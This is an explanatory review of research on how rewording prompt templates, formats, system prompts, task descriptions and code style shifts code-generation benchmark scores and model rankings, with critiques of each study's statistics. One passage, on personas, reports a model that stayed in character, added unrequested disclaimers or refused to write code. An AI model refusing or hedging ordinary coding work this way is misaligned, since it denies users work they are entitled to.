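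Some other changes are too large to explain this way. On a test-writing task, replacing "Your test method should begin with:" with "Initiate your test method with:" lowered CodeLlama-13B's score from 78% to 46% but raised Mistral-7B's from 50% to 55%. Pan and colleagues chose such examples because the changes were large, so they don't show the typical effect of rewording a prompt.

The best evidence that templates matter comes from the repeated runs at five temperatures on the output-prediction task, where the template's effect clearly exceeded the noise for every model. The F values also give a rough idea of the effect's size. Each template's average covers 25 runs, so CodeLlama-7B's F of 78 implies that the variance between templates is (78 − 1)/25, or about 3.1, times the variance between runs. The standard deviation between templates is therefore about 1.8 times the standard deviation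 between runs. This ratio is between 1.5 and 1.9 for all three CodeLlama models and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but about 13 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 17 for CodeQwen-7B.

Oddly, the best template improved the scores of DeepSeek-Coder and CodeQwen on this task by only 2.9% and 5.0%. Most of the variation therefore probably came from templates that made the score much worse, which a measure of the largest gain ignores. (Such a collapse may mean only that the scoring script couldn't find the answer.)

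Pan and colleagues conclude that template and temperature have independent effects, because the F values for their interaction are small. But they ran each combination of template and temperature only five times. For CodeLlama-7B, the interaction variance, adjusted for the number of runs, is about a quarter of the template variance. The best template at one temperature may therefore not be the best at another.

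They also found correlations between capability and sensitivity ranging from −0.40 to 0.71, depending on the task. These don't settle whether more capable models are less sensitive, because they measured sensitivity by Z, the original template's distance from the average, which can be small even when a model's scores vary greatly. The gains hint that more capable models may be less sensitive. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for instance, never gained more than 2.1% outside defect detection.

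### Did the ranking of the models change?

Kendall's W, which is 1 when every template ranks the models in the same order, was high for the full set of ten models on most tasks. It was often lower within a family of related models:

| Task | All ten models | CodeLlama (3 models) | Llama 3 and 3.1 (2) | Qwen (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the input | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Predict the output | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
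| Write tests, overall | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Write tests, line | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Write tests, branch | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Write tests, path | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Detect defects | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Write a test from a bug report | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

With 100 templates, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between two templates. So on six of the eight tasks, two templates would typically give rankings with a correlation of 0.86 or more. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because models of different designs and generations differ widely in ability.

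The lower values within families partly reflect how W behaves with few models. With only two models, W is the square of the difference between their shares of wins. On the line task, one of the two Llama 3 models won with about 85 of the 100 templates, yet their W is only 0.49. Pan and colleagues count a W below 0.85 as weak to moderate agreement, and two models fall below that threshold unless one of them wins with at least 97 templates.

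Two of the low values do reflect unstable rankings. The Llama 3 models' W of 0.06 on tests from bug reports corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38. The three CodeLlama models have a W of 0.01 on defect detection, which is what 100 random rankings would produce on average. Size would give no advantage if all three were guessing, which could explain why the largest doesn't win consistently despite having almost five times as many parameters as the smallest.

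### Do good templates work for other models?

For each pair of models, Pan and colleagues compared the 20 best templates for one with the 20 best for the other. They measured overlap as the number of templates on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap across all pairs was between 0.11 and 0.21, depending on the task, and they conclude that good templates transfer poorly between models.

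Two random lists of 20 templates from 100 share four on average, out of 36 distinct templates, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.11. The observed figures correspond to between four and seven shared templates. Knowing which templates suit one model therefore gives very little information about which suit another.

This could mean that different templates suit different models, or that many of the templates are about equally good. In the second case, a model's top 20 would be largely luck, and other models couldn't be expected to share it. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by splitting the benchmark's cases into two halves and comparing the same model's top 20 on each half. If that overlap were also near 0.11, the model would have no stable set of best templates for other models to share.

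*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with templates used for training. Models shared the same best single template on only about 30% of datasets, and choosing templates at random was the most stable strategy.

### Three more capable models

To save money, Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on only ten templates per task. They chose nine of these to cover different numbers of edit types, and for each number they took the templates that had changed the open models' scores most. This selection should have exaggerated the template's effect.

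On the six Python tasks, however, the largest gain for any of the three models was 4.2%, and most gains were below 1.5%. Pan and colleagues take this as further evidence that good templates don't transfer. A simpler explanation is that the template hardly affected these models on those tasks, since neither good nor bad templates seem to have made much difference.

The two Java tasks were different. Gains on defect detection ranged from 20% to 33%, and all three models scored below their averages with the original template. On tests from bug reports, the reasoning model gained 116%, but its score with the original template was 2.5 standard deviations below its average. The gain is therefore due as much to that low score as to the other nine templates.

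The original template was more than one standard deviation from the average in 33% of the combinations. Pan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the three models are sensitive too, but roughly the same percentage would again be expected by chance.

### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) made a larger change to the template. They arranged the same elements (a persona, instructions, examples, the output format and the user's request) as plain text, as Markdown with headings, as JSON, or as YAML, another format for structured data. They tested four OpenAI models on several benchmarks, including HumanEval, with these pass@1 scores in percent:

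| Format | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40.2 | 37.2 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| Markdown | 54.3 | 48.2 | 75.6 | 86.6 |
| YAML | 42.7 | 37.2 | 68.3 | 85.4 |
| JSON | 59.8 | 57.9 | 22.0 | 86.6 |

The prompt format changed the scores of both GPT-3.5 models by about 20 points, or more than 30 of the 164 problems. GPT-4-turbo's scores varied by less than four points, and its scores with the best and worst formats did not differ significantly (p = 0.055). That p-value is, if anything, too low, because He and colleagues picked the two most different formats after seeing the results.

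GPT-4-32k scores only 22% with JSON, which puts it last in that format, although it is well ahead of both GPT-3.5 models in the other three. When He and colleagues read its JSON answers, they found that it had usually written out its reasoning and then stopped without writing any code. The low score therefore reflects a real failure to complete the task in that format, but it doesn't measure how well the model programs.

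The effect of a format also depends on the benchmark. He and colleagues tested the models on FIND, where the model sees five inputs and their outputs from an unknown function and has to write the function. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.9% with plain text and 5.2% with Markdown, although Markdown had done better than plain text on HumanEval. GPT-4-turbo scored between 20.1% and 20.7% in all four formats.

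Some of their other results need more caution. The abstract gives a variation of up to 40% for GPT-3.5-turbo in code translation, but the largest difference in the paper's tables for that kind of task is about 18%. The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure similarity to a reference text without running the code. The prompt formats also didn't always contain the same information. For a task about finding names in financial documents, the YAML prompt leaves out a sample answer and the instruction for documents with no names.

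*PromptResponse* repeats the comparison on HumanEval with GPT-4o, using default settings and ten runs per problem. A script sorted the parts of each original prompt into labelled fields without changing the wording or correcting spelling mistakes. The average pass rate was 90.1% with JSON, 89.0% with Markdown, 88.6% with the original prompts and 87.3% with YAML.

None of the three new formats differed significantly from the original, but the statistical test treated the versions as if they contained unrelated problems. Judging by how many problems had pass rates between 0 and 1, the difference between two versions should have a standard error of only about 0.6 points from random generation. The 2.8-point gap between JSON and YAML is probably real for these 164 problems, but it is small and doesn't show which format would be better on others.

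A fifth version had a much lower pass rate, 74.8%. For this one, a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had rewritten the docstrings to make them clearer and more helpful. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 18.3% of the rewritten problems, compared with 3.7% of the originals. *PromptResponse* suggests that Mistral may have tailored the prompts to itself, making them less suitable for GPT-4o. But only a sample of the rewritten docstrings was checked, so errors in meaning are at least as likely an explanation. If GPT-4o usually solves a problem but fails all ten attempts at the rewritten version, the rewrite may well have changed the task.

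### Longer system prompts

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo compared five system prompts of 21 to 117 tokens (words or parts of words), each adding a rule to the one before. They tested the prompts with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and the general-purpose model GPT-OSS-20B on 230 Java and 230 Python problems.

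The models received either no examples, the same three examples for every problem, or three examples chosen for their similarity to the problem. Cheng and Mastropaolo scored each combination by pass@1 at temperature zero, and by pass@1 and pass@5 at temperature 1, which gives 360 configurations. They then compared each longer prompt with the shortest, problem by problem. The number of statistically significant differences was:

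| Examples in the prompt | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| The same three each time | 28 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Three similar ones | 31 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Without examples, the system prompt rarely made a detectable difference. Five of the seven significant Java results were drops in the smallest model's scores, and that model may have had difficulty following several rules at once.

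The Java results varied far more across system prompts when examples were included. At temperature zero and without examples, the largest Qwen model solved between 37% and 43% of the Java problems, depending on the system prompt. With the three fixed examples, it solved 7% with the shortest prompt and up to 30% with the longer ones. The longer prompts helped mostly by offsetting the drop caused by the examples. An evaluator who tested system prompts only with these examples would greatly overestimate how much the system prompt matters in general.

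Cheng and Mastropaolo attribute the contrast between the languages to Java's stricter and wordier syntax. They may be right, but the quality or layout of the similar examples could also be responsible, because those examples came from a different dataset for each language. The contrast is much weaker in the results without examples, which avoid this problem.

In one of Cheng and Mastropaolo's case studies, the task is to write a Java method that reads a stream of data into a buffer. The largest Qwen model passed with only one of the five system prompts, the one that told it to reason privately before writing code. The passing program was identical to a failing one from another prompt, except that the failing program also contained the line `this.position = 0`. In the official solution, the surrounding class has no `position` field, and the corresponding field is called `pointer`. Cheng and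 Mastropaolo present this as an effect of the prompt, but none of the five system prompts gives the field's name, so the model may simply have avoided a wrong guess when it passed.

There is less evidence about more recent models. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) tested Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on coding tasks with and without personas. Without a persona, they solved 92% and 97% of the tasks, and no persona improved on that. One persona lowered Opus to 67%, largely because the model stayed in character and added disclaimers or refused to write code, but lowered GPT-5.5 only to 95%. A persona changes what the prompt asks for much more than a reworded template does, but the experiment shows that a high score with a neutral prompt doesn't guarantee a high score with every prompt.

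### Thirty-four models on paraphrased questions

Studies outside programming disagree about how stable rankings are. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, reading and general knowledge. GPT-4o mini paraphrased each of the almost 53,000 questions five times, while the template around them stayed the same.

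Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random versions of each benchmark, using either the original wording or one of the paraphrases for each question. On every benchmark, the ranking of models by median score across these versions had a Kendall's τ above 0.9 with the original ranking. A τ of 0.9 means that about 95% of model pairs stay in the same order.

Accuracy was less stable. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than they typically did with the paraphrases, and only one scored lower. These counts show the direction of the change but not its size, because averaging over thousands of questions makes the random versions' scores nearly identical, so even a small difference stands out. Average accuracy over all models and benchmarks was about 0.59 with the original questions and 0.54 with the first set of paraphrases, so the drop was probably around five points.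 Lunardi and colleagues suggest that some models had seen the original questions in training. They found slightly more affected models on older benchmarks, but the trend was not significant.

The choice of models is a major reason the ranking was stable. Their average accuracies ranged from 0.24 to 0.87, and a loss of five points can't reverse a gap of 30. Six of the models scored 0.24, about what guessing among four options would give, and had almost identical scores on every benchmark. They probably chose the same option for every question, so a paraphrase could hardly change their scores.

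The design also allows the effects of individual wordings to cancel out. If some paraphrases help a model and others hurt it, its average score over thousands of questions barely changes. But a new template applies to every question, so adding more questions doesn't average its effect away. Lunardi and colleagues mention that rewording their own template made no difference to the answers, but they didn't test this systematically. Their result is therefore good evidence about rewording individual questions, but only weak evidence about changing the template.

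Even so, their rankings were not clearly more stable than those of Pan and colleagues, who reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In both studies, models with very different abilities mostly kept their order, while the order of models with similar scores was less certain.

Rankings are much less secure if someone can choose the wording to favour a particular model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models on 11 tasks, with about 40 prompts per task. Choosing among those prompts could put any of the six models first, including those that came last with the benchmark's default prompt.

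## How far do scores move when the task description itself is reworded?

In the main studies that reworded each task's description, average scores usually fell by less than four percentage points, although one model's fell by eight. Most of these studies tested older models.

### Eighteen ways to write a careless request

In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to test only the variations that real users produce. They drew up 25 candidates from 43 papers and their own experience, then asked practitioners whether each could occur in practice. Among the 52 respondents who had used a language model to write code, "yes" was the most common answer for 18 of the 25. Synonyms had the most support (96%), while repeated words and swapped neighbouring words narrowly qualified at 50%. Most respondents rejected randomly scrambled letters, which earlier robustness tests had used.

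A script applied the 18 variations, and three combinations of them, to HumanEval and to 427 MBPP problems. Two of the researchers read every prompt and fixed those that looked unnatural or didn't show the intended variation. Synonyms needed the most work, as only 21% of the HumanEval prompts with synonyms looked natural at first. One of the unnatural prompts had "queer digits" in place of "odd digits". The automatic paraphraser often changed almost nothing, so the team also rewrote many of its sentences.

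Six open code models with 6 to 15.5 billion parameters wrote 15 programs per prompt. Across all the variations, their average pass@1 fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP. The average decrease of 4.8% to 6.1% in the paper's abstract is a relative decrease for a single variation, which turns the request into a question ("Can you write a function…?").

On MBPP, phrasing the task as a question lowered the average most, to 44.2%. InCoder, the weakest model, fell from 19.7% to 15.6%. Random generation can't explain the drop in the average. Even if every program had a 50% chance of passing, the standard error of the difference would be less than 0.4 points. On HumanEval, questions (30.3%) lowered the average about as much as paraphrased sentences (30.0%), spaces inside words (30.0%) and typos (30.1%). Extra spaces between words lowered the average by about half a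 point on both benchmarks, though the drop on HumanEval could be chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that programmers phrase their requests as statements. That may have been good advice for these models, but when requests were phrased as questions, WizardCoder, which had extra training on instructions, lost only one point on MBPP and none on HumanEval. For models that mainly continue a text, a question may be an unusual way to introduce a function. The advice probably matters less for current assistants, since their developers train them to answer requests in any form.

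In the paper's opening example, StarCoder was given the original prompt and wrote correct code to count the distinct characters in a string regardless of case. When the prompt contained the word "it" twice in a row, its code didn't convert the string to lower case. A single failure like this can be misleading, because StarCoder's HumanEval score was 33.9% both with the original prompts and with repeated words.

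### Ten strategies and 12,834 prompts

In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used ten strategies to alter HumanEval prompts, making up to ten versions of each prompt per strategy. Four of the strategies change the task description, and they produced about half of the 12,834 prompts. They add typos, replace words with synonyms, have GPT-4o paraphrase the description, or have GPT-4o improve it using the function's first line and examples. The other six change names in the function's first line or the number of examples. Five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters wrote ten programs per prompt at temperature 0.8.

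Paraphrases lowered DeepSeek-Coder's pass@1 from 68.0% to 60.1% and Llama 3.1's from 57.6% to 54.1%. The three weaker models lost between 1.5 and 3.0 points. Part of the loss may come from changes in meaning, since Wang and colleagues don't describe checking the paraphrases. In one of their examples, a request for the numbers from 0 "upto n inclusive" became "from 0 to n", which doesn't state whether to include n. The sample output in that prompt still shows that n belongs in the list, but other prompts may not have an example that supplies the missing detail.

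The paper also reports that typos in variable names can raise scores. DeepSeek-Coder rose from 68.0% to 68.9% and Llama 3.1 from 57.6% to 58.5%. With ten programs per task, random generation gives the original score a standard error of up to 1.2 points, so these gains could easily be due to chance. Typos in the description didn't raise any model's score.

A much larger gain in the same results is probably a mistake. CodeLlama's pass@1 appears to rise from 22.0% to 41.7% with GPT-4o's improved descriptions. But the paper also reports that the score for each prompt changed by an average of 11.2 points, counting rises and falls alike, so the average gain can't be almost 20 points.

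Wang and colleagues call this average size mutation bias:

$$\text{MB} = \text{average over variants of } |\,\text{correct programs from the variant} - \text{correct programs from the original}\,|$$

Mutation bias is never zero, which the paper takes as evidence that rewording affects the models. However, two sets of ten programs from the same prompt would also differ in how many pass. If each program has a 50% chance of passing, the average difference is about 1.8 programs, or 18 percentage points. Typos in variable names hardly changed DeepSeek-Coder's average score, and their mutation bias of 8.8 points may be mostly noise. For paraphrases, the bias was 16.7 points, which probably reflects a real effect.

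The paper's other new measure takes the best pass rate among a task's variants. DeepSeek-Coder scored between 77.6% and 79.1% on it with every strategy that produced several variants per task, whether the strategy misspelled a variable or rewrote the whole description. Such different changes are unlikely to help equally, so most of the gain probably comes from picking whichever variant scored highest by chance. CodeGen scored slightly below CodeLlama on the original prompts (21.8% against 22.0%) and slightly above it on this measure (26.2% against 26.0%). Both gaps are too small to show which model is better.

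### Frustrated, calm or confident

A request can also change in tone. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer at 2 a.m. who writes "I'm stuck on this recursive problem" instead of a formal specification. Their framework, PromptSE, has a language model rewrite each HumanEval description in the voice of a programmer with one of eight emotional states (focused, excited, confident, tired, calm, anxious, frustrated or stressed) and a personality profile covering technical outlook, experience and collaboration style. A junior explorer, for example, uses concrete expressions and asks for guidance.

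The rewriting has three strengths, which the paper calls distances. A distance of 0.1 means light changes of vocabulary, 0.2 a moderate change of style, and 0.3 a substantial rewrite. Thirty variants per task at each distance make 14,760 prompts. Fourteen open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families wrote 16 programs for each prompt.

PromptSE first scores each prompt by the share of its programs that pass, weighting each program by the probability that the model assigned to it. If $A(p)$ is this score for the original prompt and $A(v)$ the score for a variant, the elasticity at distance d is

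$$E(d) = 1 - \text{average of } |A(p) - A(v)|$$

over all variants at that distance and then over all tasks. The final measure, AUC-E, combines the three distances:

$$\text{AUC-E} = \frac{E(0.1) + 4E(0.2) + E(0.3)}{9}$$

Ma and colleagues describe AUC-E as a scale from 0 to 1, but a model whose scores never changed with tone would have an elasticity of 1 at every distance and an AUC-E of only 6/9, or 0.67. Multiplying AUC-E by 1.5 gives a weighted average of the elasticities. This average is 0.97 for Qwen-1.5B, the most stable model, which has an AUC-E of 0.646. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has an AUC-E of 0.403 and an average of 0.60, so a variant typically moved its weighted score on a task by about 40 points.

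The 40 points come from unsigned differences, which count gains the same as losses, so they don't mean that the model's pass rate fell by 40 points. The weighting can also make the score depend heavily on one program. A program whose log-probability (natural log) is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight. The weighted score can then jump from near 0 to near 1 when a different program becomes the most likely, even if the pass rate over the 16 programs barely changes.

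A simpler version, PromptSELight, uses ordinary pass rates and compares the original with the average of all variants at a given distance. Suppose a task has a pass rate of 0.5 with the original prompt and 0.3 and 0.7 with two variants. The PromptSELight change would be zero, because the variants also average 0.5, whereas averaging the sizes of the two differences would give 0.2. Across all the models, the average PromptSELight change was about 0.08 at every distance. Heavier rewriting had no more effect than light rewriting, which suggests that much of the 0.08 is noise or that the three distances don't differ much in practice.

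Across 14 models, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.43 (p = 0.12) between pass@1, which measures accuracy, and AUC-E, which measures stability. They conclude that the two are largely independent. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.88 to 0.25, so more accurate models could well be much less stable by this measure.

The measure itself would help produce such a pattern. The weakest of the 14 models solved 2.9% of the tasks. If its weighted scores stayed near that level, its elasticity couldn't fall below about 0.94, because it would have almost no successes to lose. This may also explain the finding that small models can be the most stable. The high stability of the smallest group comes mainly from Qwen-1.5B, which had low pass rates. Among the larger models, stability didn't rise or fall consistently with size.

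*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task's wording fixed and adds a description of the user before each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a continually updated collection of programming-contest problems. The 18 descriptions, or personas, combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.5 points lower with a persona than without one. But the team ran each prompt only once and compared all 18 personas with the same run without a persona, so luck in that run would affect every comparison.

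GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy, by contrast, rose by 3.4% to 5.7% with the personas. But Gupta and colleagues excluded a fifth of this model's answers, mostly on hard problems, because they were incomplete. The exclusions numbered 275 for prompts without a persona and between 177 and 228 for each persona, so the scores don't cover the same problems. The two models' opposite results are therefore weak evidence about whether a user's background helps or hurts accuracy.

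### When the code changes but still works

Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, instead measure how much the code itself changes when the prompt does. They replace a chosen share of the prompt's characters with neighbouring keys on the keyboard, replace a share of its words with synonyms, or have Gemini paraphrase it. Each model answers every prompt five times at temperature zero.

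The comparison uses TSED, which measures how similar two programs' syntax trees are. It counts the insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn one tree into the other, and converts the count to a score from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

The four models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. As the share of mistyped characters rose to 60%, similarity to the original code fell to about 0.3, but by then the prompts were nearly unreadable. Similarity dropped sharply as synonyms replaced up to 10% of the words, then declined slowly as they replaced more. At the highest replacement rates, Gemini's similarity stayed above 0.6, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku ended just below 0.5. Paraphrases had a similar effect to synonyms.

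These figures should be compared with a baseline, because the models' code varied even when the prompt didn't. Answers to the same unaltered prompt had a similarity of about 0.9 for Gemini and GPT-4o mini, and less for the other two models. The code was most stable for 20 well-known problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and less stable for 20 newer ones. It varied most for 22 open-ended tasks that the team wrote, such as a calculator with advanced functions. Similarity on those tasks was 0.7 with no change to the prompt and fell below 0.5 after a 10% alteration. Paleyes and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the old LeetCode problems in training and could recognise them from weak signals. Open-ended tasks also have many acceptable solutions, so some of their extra variation would be harmless.

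The team chose not to test whether the programs worked, arguing that users may see incorrect programs too and that unpredictable code is harder to review and maintain even if it runs correctly. Both points are reasonable, but a low similarity score isn't evidence of failure. In one of the examples from Wang and colleagues, two programs join numbers with spaces. One adds a space before every number except the first, and the other adds one after every number except the last, so their structure differs but their output is the same. StarCoder's faulty character counter, by contrast, differs from the correct version only in lacking `.lower()`. The hand-written rewordings by Mastropaolo and colleagues also changed many of Copilot's programs but barely changed how many passed.

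An appendix to *Code Roulette* uses four personas: a junior software engineer, a principal software engineer, an astrophysicist who programs for research, and an English teacher who has never programmed. A language model played each persona and expanded three short requests, including "Write code to make a calculator". ChatGPT and Claude then responded to the expanded prompts. For the calculator, ChatGPT gave the junior engineer a few Python classes with tests and the principal engineer a web application. When the teacher asked for the computer to write financial reports, ChatGPT offered to process the reports itself and provided no code.

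That answer may be a fair reading of what the teacher asked for. The personas could add any details they considered relevant, so their prompts are different requests, not paraphrases. The team also used only one prompt per persona and task, and judged the code by reading it. The appendix shows that people with different backgrounds might ask for different programs, but it doesn't measure how sensitive the models are to wording.

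### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases compared

The two studies with comparable pass@1 scores give these results, in percent. The columns from *NLPerturbator* are averages over six models. (The paper prints averages of 18.3 and 27.7 for synonyms, which don't match its results for the individual models, so the table uses recalculated values.)

| Description | Chen and colleagues, HumanEval | Chen and colleagues, MBPP | Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder | Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 |
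|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.8 | 47.1 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Typos | 30.1 | 45.7 | 65.4 | 57.5 |
| Synonyms | 31.2 | 46.3 | 65.2 | 57.6 |
| Paraphrase | 30.0 | 46.4 | 60.1 | 54.1 |

Synonyms did little harm in most cases. The studies disagree about paraphrases, which were clearly the most harmful change for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1 but no worse than typos for the models in *NLPerturbator*. Differences in how the paraphrases were made could explain this. Chen and colleagues rephrased selected sentences and checked them by hand, whereas Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite whole descriptions. A complete rewrite has more chances to lose a detail. It also removes more of the original wording than a few typos do, and that wording may help a model that has seen HumanEval in training.

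Typos can lower scores far more than the table shows. Romanou and colleagues found that word-level noise, such as typos and split words, lowered Qwen-32B's HumanEval score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the noise into their programs. One wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but isn't valid Python. In *NLPerturbator*, spaces inside words lowered scores by less than two points, probably because that study made only a few changes per prompt and kept them out of the code.

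The amount of change also affects comparisons within *Code Roulette*. At a rate of 10%, its synonym method replaces one word in ten, while its typo method changes one character in ten, which damages about 41% of five-letter words. The steeper fall in similarity with typos therefore doesn't show that a typo is worse than a synonym. The effect of tone is even harder to rank, because PromptSE's changes of tone also change vocabulary and sentence structure, and its main results don't separate gains from losses.

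Paul and colleagues measure how far the description of a Java task can change before the model's program behaves differently. They sort altered descriptions by their distance from the original, try them in that order until the behaviour changes, and record the distances of the last alteration that had no effect and the first that did. Smaller alterations were enough to change the behaviour on tasks with more complex solutions and on advanced topics such as multithreading (running several parts of a program at once). This may be partly chance, since on complex tasks a model is also more likely to write programs that behave differently when given the same description twice.

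### Evidence from newer models

Some newer studies reword task descriptions to try to improve them. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) reports that transformed descriptions raised the success rates of GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Coder and Mistral on harder versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The transformations included paraphrase and translation, but also rewriting the task as a series of steps, which may add guidance the original lacked.

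*StoryCoder* (2026) found no consistent benefit from paraphrasing alone. Its own method, which turns each problem into a structured story, raised pass@5 on LiveCodeBench from 65.1% to 66.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 51.4% to 53.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 61.1% to 61.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The percentages fit a set of 175 problems, so the gains would be only three, four and one problems respectively.

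*FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, uses task descriptions written by Claude. To check whether this gave Claude models an advantage, the researchers had OpenAI's Codex rewrite the descriptions of 20 tasks and tested Claude Opus 4.6 on them. The share of programs that ran rose by five percentage points, while the main performance score fell by five. The researchers had chosen those tasks because Opus scored well on them with the original wording, so the performance score would probably have fallen somewhat on a second run even without the rewording.

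These results hint that rewording has a modest effect on newer models, but confirming this would take a controlled test with many checked paraphrases and repeated runs. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on paraphrases, though only with multiple-choice questions. Paraphrases hardly affected Opus, but the worst type lowered the score of GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points, so newer models may not all react alike. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tests GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on programming tasks, but with deliberately flawed descriptions. No study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on a large set of equivalent descriptions by running the code they wrote.

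## How much does the style of the code in the prompt matter?

When researchers made ordinary style changes to the code in a prompt, such as indenting with tabs or replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, models usually lost about a tenth of their score or less. Meaningless variable names and stray blank lines lowered scores more. The largest losses came from inserting code that never runs, but some of those insertions seem to have made the task impossible.

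### One function in two styles

A complete solution to the invented task of counting the numbers above a limit might look like this:

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    """Return how many values are greater than the limit."""
    number_found = 0
    for value in values:
        if value > limit:
            number_found += 1
    return number_found
```

The next version does the same job after six changes of style:

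```python
def count_above(VAR_0, limit):
	# Return how many values are greater than the limit.
	numberFound = 0
	i = 0
	while i < len(VAR_0):
		if limit < VAR_0[i]:
			numberFound += 1
		i += 1
	return numberFound
```

One variable has a new, uninformative name, and another has changed from snake_case to camelCase. Tabs replace spaces, a comment replaces the docstring, and a `while` loop replaces the `for` loop. The two sides of the comparison are also swapped.

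Some of these changes are more natural than others. Few people would call a list `VAR_0`, but real Python code contains many names that aren't in snake_case. *code-transformed* (2026) found that the share of function names in snake_case in GitHub repositories linked to research papers rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper suggests that language models are influencing how people write code.

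Both versions of the function pass the three tests given earlier for this task. The second test, where every number equals the limit, would catch a likely mistake in swapping the comparison, which is to write `limit <= VAR_0[i]`. But tests can confirm equivalence only for the inputs they contain. For example, the first version also works on a Python set, while the second raises an error because a set has no numbered positions. This difference doesn't matter here because the task involves only lists.

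A prompt normally contains just the beginning of a function, which is not enough for tests to run. An evaluator can instead restyle the complete reference solution, run the tests on it, and then cut it off where the model should take over. If the new style changes the function's name, the tests have to call it by the new name.

### ReCode's four groups of changes

*ReCode* applies changes like these to HumanEval and MBPP. The paper claims over 30 transformations but lists 28. Ten reword the docstring, six alter the function's name, and the other twelve restyle code. An ordinary prompt contains hardly any code, so for those twelve the researchers added the first half of the reference solution and had the model write the rest.

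| Group | Examples | Drop on HumanEval | Drop on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring (10 changes) | typos, synonyms, translation into German and back | 61% | 75% |
| Function name (6) | camelCase, typos, synonyms | 42% | 47% |
| Syntax (6) | new variable names, other loops, code that never runs | 73% | 93% |
| Format (6) | tabs, blank lines, comments instead of docstrings | 43% | 46% |

The drop here is the robust drop, which is the share of its original score that a model loses when it must pass every version of every change in the group. The figures are averages over nine models with 1 to 16 billion parameters: six versions of CodeGen, two of InCoder, and GPT-J. All are very weak by current standards. The best, CodeGen-16B-mono, solved 30.5% of HumanEval from the ordinary prompts and 54.9% when given half of each solution.

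Five programmers rated how well the changes preserved meaning in 150 pairs of original and altered prompts, on a scale from 0 (totally changed) to 1 (exactly preserved). The average was 0.92, and a majority chose 1 for 90% of the pairs. The altered prompts looked less natural (0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP) than the originals (0.92), mainly because of typos and odd capital letters. The doubtful 10% of pairs matter a lot here because a single failure counts against the whole task.

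Larger models solved more tasks under these strict rules, but they lost nearly the same share of their score as smaller ones. Averaged over the four groups on HumanEval, the score dropped by 48% for CodeGen-2B-mono and 49% for the 16B version. The paper nevertheless concludes that larger size improves robustness.

### Which changes did the damage?

*ReCode* concludes that models are most sensitive to syntax changes. But its four groups of changes are hard to compare because they give a model different numbers of chances to fail. Each change with a random element has five versions per task, while each fixed change has one, so a task has up to 38 prompts for docstrings but only ten for format.

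The results for individual changes are more informative. Averaging the drops of the nine models gives these figures, in percent:

| Change to the half-written function | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Insert code that never runs | 72 | 93 |
| Give the most used variable a random name, such as `z5` | 29 | 33 |
| Insert blank lines at random | 23 | 34 |
| Turn the docstring into comments | 16 | 9 |
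| Add a blank line at the end | 11 | 20 |
| Swap `for` and `while` loops | 11 | 10 |
| Rename the most used variable `VAR_0` | 9 | 13 |
| Rename it with a name that a language model suggests | 9 | 6 |
| Swap the sides of a comparison | 6 | 0 |
| Split the longest line | 4 | 4 |
| Replace spaces with tabs, or the reverse | 3 | −2 |
| Add a blank line after the docstring | 3 | 7 |

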